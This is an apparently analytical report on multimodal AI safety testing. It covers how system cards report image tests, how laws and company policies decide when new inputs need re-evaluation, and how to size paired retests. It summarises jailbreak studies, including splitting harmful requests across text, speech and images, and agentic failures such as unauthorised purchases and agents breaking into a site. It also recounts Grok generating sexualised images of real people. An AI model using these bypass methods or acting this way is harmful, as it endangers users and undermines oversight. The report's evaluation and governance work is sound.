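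OpenAI moved to harder text prompts from real conversations because models had come close to the maximum score on the older ones. It also dropped two prompt-injection tests that recent models had mastered. It still uses the image tests, which can detect some differences, since two smaller models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, improved significantly on erotic content. But a high score is weak evidence that a model will resist deliberate attacks. GPT-4o averaged 97% in Wizwand's list, yet in Chen and colleagues' experiment it gave harmful answers to 28.4% of instructions paired with one type of attack image.

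A nearly perfect score also makes it hard to detect a decline. Suppose a test has 300 prompts and the share of safe answers falls from 98% to 96%. Failures double from 6 to 12, but the change wouldn't be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of two proportions. The number of prompts therefore affects how reassuring OpenAI's remark about hateful content is.

In addition to the tests in the card's vision section, OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace software, including email, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Astra worked from screenshots, which would make this a substantial test of image input, or read the pages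 as text, which wouldn't test image input at all.

OpenAI covers voice in a separate card for GPT-Live, and another card, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes how it screens pictures that users supply for editing. A customer who wants to know what the company has tested with sound and images has to read at least three documents.

Comparing developers is harder. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers chart reading and attacks on a model that operates a computer screen. Both involve images, but neither matches OpenAI's image refusal tests. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues complained that evaluations differed too much between organisations to compare or reproduce easily.

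### Image attacks that barely lower the score

Outside researchers have also struggled to make image tests hard enough. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on text and on text with images, and also tested two image-generation models. They gave each model ordinary safety benchmarks and then known jailbreaks. The table shows safety scores (higher is better) for the four models with complete figures in the report's summary.

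| Model | Text, benchmarks | Text, attacks | With images, benchmarks | With images, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

On text, the attacks lowered these scores by 20 to 47 points. The fifth model's score fell further, from 82.1% to 31.4% (Doubao 1.8). A developer who published only the benchmark results would have badly misled readers about how these models respond to a determined user.

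With images, Gemini 3 Pro lost 7 points, Qwen3-VL lost 4, Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed, and GPT-5.2 gained 5. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that all the models degraded substantially.

The image and text scores come from different prompts and different attacks, so we can't conclude from them that images make models harder to attack. If GPT-5.2 fails less often under attack than on the ordinary benchmark, that is more likely because the attacks were weak or used requests that were easier to recognise as harmful. Pan and colleagues used no jailbreaks, yet Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful help four times as often when they spread a request over text, speech and pictures as when they used a single form.

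Ma and colleagues also tested images in fewer ways than text. They ran the benchmarks and the attacks on both text requests and requests with images, but they tested 18 languages and compliance with regulations only in text. The results therefore don't show, for example, how a model responds to a photo of a dangerous question written in Thai. They didn't test sound or video, though Gemini 3 Pro accepts both.

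Attacks lowered the safety scores of the two image generators, from 60.0% to 54.0% for Nano Banana Pro and from 47.9% to 19.7% for Seedream 4.5. These results would count as image coverage in Rauh and colleagues' scheme, but they concern the images that models generate, so they don't show how a chatbot treats the images it receives.

### Do dangerous-capability tests use images where real tasks do?

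A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by developing a biological weapon. Whether such a test needs images depends on the task. Most of Astra's cybersecurity tests involve source code or compiled programs, and its biological design tests use genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, so leaving images out of those tests seems reasonable.

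People troubleshooting a failed laboratory experiment often have something to photograph. OpenAI uses four troubleshooting tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, but it mentions images in only one. That test contains 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

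This scoring rule makes lucky guesses rare. A model that tossed a coin for each statement would get all of them right once in 2^4 = 16 attempts on a question with four statements, and once in 2^10 = 1,024 on one with ten. Guessing would therefore score at most about 6%, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options.

OpenAI reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. Its warning level is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%. Counting refusals as correct, so that safety training can't lower the measured ability, raises the score to 63.1%, which implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions.

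The result is alarming, but it doesn't show how much the images contributed. OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for questions with and without images, or a score for the illustrated questions with the images removed.

Those figures would matter for the other three troubleshooting tests too, because they seem to describe failed experiments in words. An expert who writes such a description has already done part of the diagnosis by deciding which details are important. A novice might not know what to mention but could still take a photo. Text-only tests may therefore understate how much Astra can help novices if it reads laboratory photos well, and overstate it if it reads them poorly. On one of the three tests, which asks how to correct errors in published procedures, Astra scored 45.4% even with refusals counted as correct, below the warning level of 54%. This uncertainty didn't affect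 the decision about Astra, since OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk anyway, but it could matter for a model that is close to the warning level on every test.

A more serious mismatch is that the card shows how well Astra answers virology questions that may come with a picture, but apparently not how reliably it refuses dangerous biology requests that include one. On OpenAI's most dangerous biology prompts, 99.8% of Astra's responses were safe. In a separate test by SecureBio, a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI doesn't mention images in either test. None of the six areas in Wizwand's list of image tests is specifically about biology, though illicit content or attack planning could include some. Models refuse mixed requests less reliably than typed ones, so a test of whether Astra refuses dangerous biology requests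 with images would be the most informative.

### What a missing result can mean

When a card doesn't mention images, the developer may never have tested with them, may have left out an unremarkable result, or may have included images in a larger test without saying so. OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, for instance, could contain photos users attached. Rauh and colleagues faced the same problem in their survey and concluded that developers either often don't assess some harms or don't report the assessments.

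Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold results. OpenAI's public summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards leaves out details that could help attackers, and the full report may contain image tests. A developer may therefore have run tests that its card omits, but outsiders can't give it credit for tests they know nothing about.

Two existing proposals would remove some of the ambiguity. Raza and colleagues suggest writing "N/A" where no suitable test exists, so readers can tell when a result is missing for that reason. Rauh and colleagues label each evaluation with both the modality it tests and the modalities the model accepts, because people often run text-only tests on multimodal models. Neither proposal gives a full list of untested inputs, but a developer could combine them in one table, with a row for each risk area and a column for each input or common combination.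 Each cell would contain a result or one of four entries: "not tested", "no suitable test", "withheld" or "see another card".

OpenAI already discloses similar limits elsewhere in the Astra card. It names an interface that its monitoring for misaligned behaviour doesn't cover, and reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't finish its planned tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. A statement that nobody had tested biology refusals with photos would be a similar disclosure.

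Such a list could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. The risk seems small for ordinary inputs, since anyone with access to a chatbot can attach a photo and see what happens. For biological or cyber risks, the developer could use the "withheld" entry.

A bigger problem is that developers could fill in the cells after too little testing, for example by running ten easy photos, seeing no failures and writing "tested". By the same calculation as for a clean run of text prompts, ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Each cell should include the number of test items and the date when the developer last made the test harder.

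## What do laws and company policies require when a model gains a new input?

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the EU's code for the most advanced AI models, don't automatically require a new evaluation when a model gains a new kind of input. Most of these documents require one only if the change makes an earlier safety judgement unreliable, and the developer usually decides whether it does. EU and UK platform laws are stricter about timing, because they require companies to assess some changes before launching them.

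Suppose a developer sells a text-only model and then lets it accept live video from a phone camera, with no other change. Three voluntary company policies on severe risks could apply: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is also voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

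| Document | Main reason to assess again | Does live video count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A changed deployment that could reach a danger threshold and that earlier reports don't cover | Only if the earlier reports no longer fit |
| Anthropic | Elapsed time, or a significantly more capable model | Usually not until the next scheduled report |
| Google | New capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement | It should prompt a check if it came from new training |
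| Code of Practice | Any change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Probably, and before release |

### Three company policies

OpenAI's policy applies when the company deploys a model, or changes an existing deployment, in a way that could plausibly cross one of its capability thresholds, if the current safeguards report doesn't already deal with the risks involved. OpenAI gives the example of "significant new features" that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

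Live video could affect biological risk because a novice could point a phone at a failed experiment instead of describing it. If OpenAI had concluded from typed questions that a model was too weak to help, it would have reason to retest the model. If it already treated the model as dangerous, it might need to retest the safeguards but not the capability, because a text-only filter could miss a request whose dangerous part is on camera. In unclear cases, an internal group of OpenAI leaders decides whether the policy applies.

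Many ordinary failures fall outside this policy, whatever kind of input the model takes. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A video assistant that misread medicine labels would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't trigger this kind of review.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it plans to change the policy. By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify the model. A newer rule, in force since August 7, 2026, requires monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools. This rule may help OpenAI catch bad behaviour, but it doesn't require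 a new evaluation when, for example, a tool that used to return text starts returning screenshots.

Google's is the only one of the three company policies that mentions modality in its rule for reassessing models. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check for new capabilities or better performance, Google compares versions after each round of *post-training* (the training that follows a model's initial training), taking into account the model's origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores.

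A version trained to interpret video should therefore get at least this comparison. But a developer can add video without new training, by switching on an ability the model already had or by connecting an outside tool. A check scheduled after post-training could miss both. Google commits more generally to managing risks before and after deployment "as appropriate", which could include a check in these cases but doesn't guarantee one.

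The risks a company chooses to track also affect what it would test. Google tracks harmful manipulation, and a model that can watch a user's face might become better at persuading them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. It still considers manipulation under a separate document for legal compliance, but thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. If both companies added the same video feature, only Google would have a policy reason to test for manipulation before release.

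Anthropic reviews its models mainly on a schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It has a similar rule for some models that it uses only internally, and neither rule mentions new inputs.

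The public could wait about seven months for a risk report that covers a new input. Each report describes the models available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added live video the day after that date, that report could omit it, and the next might not appear for another six months. Anthropic could test the feature sooner and might describe the tests in a system card, but the reporting rule wouldn't require that.

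The policy also includes a plan that may be more relevant to video, which is to maintain or improve Anthropic's current protections against weapons misuse. Those protections include filters that screen requests and answers. If the filters couldn't interpret video, adding it as an input could weaken the protections even if the model were no more capable than before. Anthropic would have to test the filters with video to know whether it was keeping to its plan.

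### Why computing power is a poor trigger

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts gains from better training methods. In 2024, the company extended the three-month interval to six months after finishing one round three days late and concluding that extra time produced better tests (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy's rules for publishing risk analyses no longer include a trigger based on computing power.

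Computing power is a poor indicator of whether a new input is risky. The projector that Iskandar and colleagues trained was tiny compared with their language model, and adding a video tool may require no training at all. A rule that applied only after a fourfold increase in computing power would cover neither case.

Training compute still helps determine which companies and models the law covers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk on a large scale, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. Other rules determine when the developer of a model above the threshold has to assess it again.

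### What the EU code adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a rule for the video case. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that follows the code must write a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation, such as a change in the model's capabilities, the tools it can use, or the products built on it.

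Live video isn't on the list, but it would probably qualify if the original explanation relied on text-only tests. Suppose a company had argued that its model posed little biological risk because it couldn't diagnose failed experiments from typed descriptions. That argument wouldn't cover what the model could do with a live view of the laboratory. If the company had instead shown that a filter on the written answers stopped dangerous help regardless of the request, more of its argument might still hold.

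Timing is the code's main advantage over the company policies. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it has to finish the risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. The process has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, including with model evaluations.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add protections and assess the risks again.

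The evaluations must use "the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". The company can reuse earlier results that still apply, so adding a camera wouldn't require it to repeat every text test. It would need video tests wherever video could change the risk.

The code also requires lighter checks throughout a model's life. Companies choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, computing power, stage of development, who has access, or what the model can access and do. A company could make the addition of a modality one of these trigger points. A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will be out within a month.

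Most of this testing may never become public. The AI Office gets the full report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore have tested video thoroughly for the regulator without mentioning those tests in a system card.

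Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also reads the code as requiring the full process before a significant update to an existing model. But companies don't have to follow the code. They can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing those requirements on August 2, 2026, according to the same overview.

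The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the modality and format of the model's inputs and outputs. A developer who added video input would have to record it there, which is a much smaller duty than testing it.

### How OpenAI restates the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises how the company meets the EU code and California's law. Its account of when to update a report is narrower than the code's in several places.

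| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Capabilities, behaviour or access, including access to new tools | Capabilities, with further training as the example |
| Changes in use | Any material change in how people use the model or build it into products | A change in use or integration that materially increases risk |
| Six-month update for top models | Required unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides whether an update is needed, using similar exceptions |
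| Exception when nothing has changed | Capabilities, behaviour and access are all unchanged | Capabilities haven't materially changed |

The difference could matter for live video. Under the code, a material change in how people use the model can be a reason to reassess it. In OpenAI's version, the change has to increase risk materially, which the company may not know until it has tested the model with video. If an outside tool supplied the video, OpenAI could also argue that the model's own capabilities hadn't changed.

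OpenAI presents its list as examples, so it doesn't rule out other reasons for an update. If OpenAI has signed the code, its summary can't reduce its obligations. But employees deciding whether a launch needs a review may well use the company's version, and its examples give them less reason to review a new tool or input.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

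The law requires each large developer to explain in a published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It doesn't define a substantial modification, so developers largely set their own test. Google's two conditions, a material gain in capability and a threat to the earlier judgement, amount to such a test. OpenAI describes when it updates reports for models covered by EU law, but gives no separate test for California.

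Even if live video did count as a substantial modification, the report might barely mention it. SB 53 requires developers to list a model's *output* modalities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its input modalities. Adding video input to a model that answers in text doesn't change its output modality, though readers might learn about the video from the intended uses.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses California's requirements in a separate document. SB 53 might offer no remedy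 if either company broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy.

### Platform laws and Grok's image editing

The EU and UK platform laws cover harms well below the level of a catastrophe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and also before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The UK's Online Safety Act applies to many smaller services as well. Before making a significant change to a service's design or operation, the provider must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. Providers of services that children are likely to use have a similar duty for content harmful to children.

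Neither law mentions new AI modalities. How they apply to live video would depend on the service. A social network that let an AI model watch users' broadcasts would probably need to assess the change under the UK law. A chatbot whose users can't share content with each other may fall outside that law unless it also works as a search engine or produces pornography.

X, Elon Musk's social network, became a test of both laws. In late December 2025, it added a button that let users ask Grok, its built-in chatbot, to edit pictures that other people had posted. The button made it much easier to give the model a stranger's photograph, but it didn't add a new modality, because Grok could already edit images.

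Users soon asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the images showed children. The results often appeared publicly, in replies to the original post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images generated from scratch as well as edits, so it doesn't show how many began as a photo of a real person.

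On January 9, 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests in Grok's public replies. Less than a week later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

On January 12, 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom began examining whether X had updated its risk assessments before making significant changes to its service. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings that covered whether X had assessed Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report on them before launching them. Neither regulator had found that X broke the law when it opened its case, and both cases were still open at the end of the month.

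A rule that depends only on new modalities would have missed the button, because Grok already accepted images. A rule about significant changes to a service fits this case much better. The company policies for severe risks would also have helped little, since sexualised images of individuals fall far below their thresholds for deaths or economic damage.

### Medical devices

US rules for medical devices give the regulator more control. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must make a new submission before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or with a major change in its intended use.

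A new input doesn't always require a submission to the FDA. The manufacturer first decides whether one is needed and must document that decision, though the FDA can later disagree. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency gave the example of software that detects an irregular heartbeat from heart-rate data and then starts using blood-oxygen readings as well. It distinguished this from making software work with another manufacturer's scanner, where the type of data stays the same. Either change could affect accuracy, but a new type of data also raises the question of whether it is medically relevant to the result.

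Manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in 2022. The plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If a later change follows the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

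For example, a manufacturer could plan to accept heart recordings from a new brand of sensor, and specify the test data and minimum accuracy in advance. If the software missed that minimum, the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release the change. The plan also has to be specific and keep the device within its intended use, so a general promise to add video later wouldn't be enough. A text-based symptom checker that started examining patients by camera would probably need a new submission, assuming it was a regulated device.

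AI developers could do something similar under the EU code, but without the regulator's advance approval. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If a company listed "the model accepts video", adding live video would itself be a reason to update the report, and the company would have to complete the new risk assessment before launch.

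## How much should be tested again, and when is it worth the cost?

Laws and company policies mostly leave developers to decide how much to test again. A reasonable rule is to give every new type of input a small test before release, then decide how much more to test based on the results and the possible harm. Some researchers and companies would test more than that, and others put more weight on what happens after release.

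### Four policies

A developer could run a full evaluation for every new modality. Pan and colleagues write that adding modalities often compromises safety and that earlier benchmarks don't cover the combinations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), about systems that predict their physical surroundings, explains that a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of everything that depends on it, so old results may no longer hold. The main objection to a full evaluation is that, if the language model hasn't changed, it will repeat many typed tests whose results are very unlikely to differ. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply a principle of EU law to AI evaluations, under which regulators shouldn't require an evaluation if an equally effective one would be less of a burden.

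A claim such as "this assistant is safe for customers" rests on a chain of evidence, and Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, would retest only the links that an update affects. Test questions and scoring rules can often stay, but claims about the model's answers need new evidence if the model has changed materially. It can be hard to know what changed, because a company that rents a model from a developer may not be told, and the developer can overlook a side effect. Reynolds would therefore retest more when it is unclear what changed or the stakes are high.

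Others would test after every update, even if it adds no new type of input. *RADE* (2026) recommends using a permanent set of test requests plus a fresh set each time. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) says makers of medical AI should reapply their original measures after any modification. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks for at least a spot check after any fine-tuning of an openly released model. The best argument for this policy is that a model can become less safe even when the types of input it accepts stay the same, as Kimi-Audio did after training on harmless recordings.

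The objection to retesting is its cost, which *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce. If the old and new models give the same answer, the new one can't be worse on that input, so people need to check only the disagreements. In replays of past updates, 56% of the harmless ones needed no human labels. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. But the method's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, which make up much of safety testing. The method also needs an answer from the old model to compare with, so it can't be used on photos if the old model accepted only text.

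The fourth policy is to rely on monitoring after release. No developer covered here relies on it alone, but OpenAI gives it a large role. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which employees used a model built for long tasks and it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

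Reynolds objects that letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to learn whether it is safe only shifts the burden elsewhere. OpenAI's example partly avoids this problem because the first users were its own staff. Monitoring is also weakest where the input is new, since software that reads transcripts can't detect a mocking voice. Someone must also act on what monitoring finds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% on this point because its framework didn't explain how a new risk found after release would lead to further analysis. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), based on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor at all.

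### Should a new input trigger a test automatically?

Without a fixed rule for when to retest, a developer has to decide whether a new type of input is risky before testing it, which means guessing the result of the test. The people guessing may also be under pressure to launch. A fixed rule removes the guess and makes it harder to argue for skipping the test.

The argument against requiring new tests whenever a model gains a modality is that a new modality is a poor indicator of new risk. Such a rule would have missed Grok's photo-editing button on X, and it would cover features that add almost no risk. If it always required an expensive evaluation, developers would also have a reason to avoid it by describing live video as "a series of images".

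These objections are much weaker if any change to the inputs a product accepts, the content its tools return or the actions it can take triggers only a small, cheap test. Mougan and colleagues similarly suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In their cybersecurity example, the cheapest test is to show the model the piece of code that contains the weakness. A model that still can't exploit it is unlikely to carry out a real attack.

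Evaluators can reasonably stop after a clean result on a simple test of dangerous abilities, but the same result is a weaker reason to stop when testing refusals. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will probably fail the real one, whereas a model that refuses a plainly worded request may still help with a disguised one.

### What the re-test contains

Suppose a company's customer assistant accepts text and images and is about to accept speech. The testers first list the new input combinations. Text and images allow three, and adding speech makes seven, so four are new: speech alone, speech with text, speech with an image, and all three. If the app doesn't let people type during a call, the testers can drop the two that include both speech and text.

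Evaluators may not be able to test everything that remains in equal depth. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests handling the same problem for languages with full testing for priority languages, less for a second group and a minimum for the rest. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because attackers can pick the weakest one. The same reasoning applies to combinations of inputs.

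Next, the testers rerun the old text tests. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, compared text models with versions trained to accept other inputs. The table shows attack success rates on typed harmful requests from the HarmBench test set.

| Original text model | Extended model | Added input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Images and video | 15.9% | 11.4% |
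| Qwen2-7B | LLaVA-OneVision | Images | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | LLaVA-Video | Images and video | 15.9% | 36.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images | 24.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Images | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2-Audio | Audio | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The same starting model became safer on text when one developer adapted it and more than twice as likely to give harmful help when another did, so nobody could have predicted the result from the type of input. Zhu and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL-7B as the only exception to the decline, but their figures show that Qwen2-Audio improved too. Qwen2-Audio may have scored 0% for harmful help because it had become too weak to give useful harmful answers, rather than because it had become better at refusing. Its score on a maths test fell from 8.6% to 2.2%.

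If the language model is unchanged, evaluators can rerun fewer text tests, but they still need to rerun some. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that new tools, memory and workflows can change a model's behaviour without new training, and recommends testing the exact configuration that users will get.

Testers should compare old and new results request by request, because averages can hide changes that cancel out. If 20 of 1,000 requests change from refused to answered and another 20 change the other way, the refusal rate stays the same. *RADE* measures the share of requests whose outcome changes, which is 4% in this example, and treats each changed request as something to inspect. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score moved by 0.7 points, while scores on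 individual questions moved by 6.8 points on average.

The testers then run matched requests in the new combinations, including some that split the request between speech and a photo. They also check that the model understood each request. To claim that the assistant understands speech, the company also needs a blind baseline for its ability tests.

Testers also need to know whether their judge can detect the failures. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers rises from 5% on text to 10% on speech. A judge that catches every unsafe answer to typed requests but only half of those to spoken requests will report 5% for both and miss the increase. Testers can check for this by giving the judge recordings with known failures. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating judges separately for each language, after judges tested in ten languages disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and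 Telugu. Validating them separately for each modality makes just as much sense.

Finally, some harms have no text equivalent, such as replying in the caller's own voice or missing distress in the caller's voice. Testers can't compare these with a matched text version, so they need to set a maximum acceptable failure rate instead. By the rule of three, they need 300 varied tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in less than about 1% of cases.

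### How many matched requests?

Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 5% on text and 10% on images. Of all requests, 2% get an unsafe answer only as text, 7% only as an image, 3% in both forms, and 88% in neither. The testers want 80% *power*, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference this large. They also want a *5% significance level*, which means at most a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

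Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for a paired test, in which every request appears in both forms:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The variance is the share of requests on which the two forms disagree, minus the difference squared:

variance = (0.02 + 0.07) − 0.05² = 0.0875

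n = 7.85 × 0.0875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 275

A slightly more careful version uses the variance without a difference for the 1.96 and the variance with one for the 0.84:

n = (1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √0.0875)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 280

If the text and image groups contain different requests, their variances add up:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 in each group

The paired test therefore needs 280 requests and 560 answers, while separate samples need about 860 requests and 860 answers. Pairing helps because both sides get the same mix of easy and hard requests.

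Only the requests that give different results as text and as images show which form is worse. Of the 280 requests, about 20 would be unsafe only as images and 6 only as text, so the comparison depends on about 26 requests. The number of questions in a benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to its precision. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. A test of that size can reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more.

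The required number changes a great deal with the assumptions, as these results from the more careful formula show.

| What the testers want to detect | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10%, with 7% unsafe only as images and 2% only as text | 280 |
| 5% to 10%, with 5% unsafe only as images and none only as text | 155 |
| 5% to 10%, with 10% unsafe only as images and 5% only as text | 470 |
| The 280-request case, for four input combinations at once | 400 |
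| 5% to 6%, with 5% unsafe only as images and 4% only as text | 7,100 |

The first three rows have the same two rates of unsafe answers and differ only in how often the forms disagree. Testers rarely know the disagreement rate in advance, so they should estimate it with a small pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) covers medical trials with the same problem, in which researchers re-estimate the disagreement rate partway through and keep the target difference fixed. When testers test four combinations, the significance level for each drops to 1.25% so that the risk of any false alarm stays at about 5%.

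Other factors increase the number of requests needed. If the model understands only 80% of the images, testers need about 350 requests to get 280 usable pairs. If the requests come in families of similar wording, Kaur's correction of 1.9 would raise the 280 to roughly 530. Models also answer the same request differently from one run to the next, which adds random disagreements. Running the typed version twice shows how common these are. One answer per request is enough to compare average rates, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that one to three answers can't show how often a particular request would fail if repeated many times.

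A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that images are as safe as text. With 280 requests, the testers would usually miss an increase of one or two percentage points. They should publish the range of differences consistent with their data, so that readers can judge whether the worst case would be acceptable.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

A voice mode varies in more ways than whether someone speaks or types. Language, accent, noise and tone could all matter, and testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering every pair of settings at least once. Suppose there are three factors with two settings each, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations. Four tests cover all the pairs:

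| Request | Image | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | None | English |
| Typed | Attached | Thai |
| Spoken | None | Thai |
| Spoken | Attached | English |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings. This method reduces testing more as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures come from a few interacting factors. These four tests would miss a failure that happens only when somebody speaks Thai and attaches an image, because no row combines speech, Thai and an image.

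Wan and Wang (2026), in *M^3-Test*, measured how much this approach misses. They damaged images in five ways, such as blurring, and the accompanying questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gives 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations, of which 25 are enough to cover every pair of settings. They ran all 400 on 1,500 questions with four open models, so they knew which failures a smaller set of tests would have missed. The study measured wrong answers, not unsafe ones.

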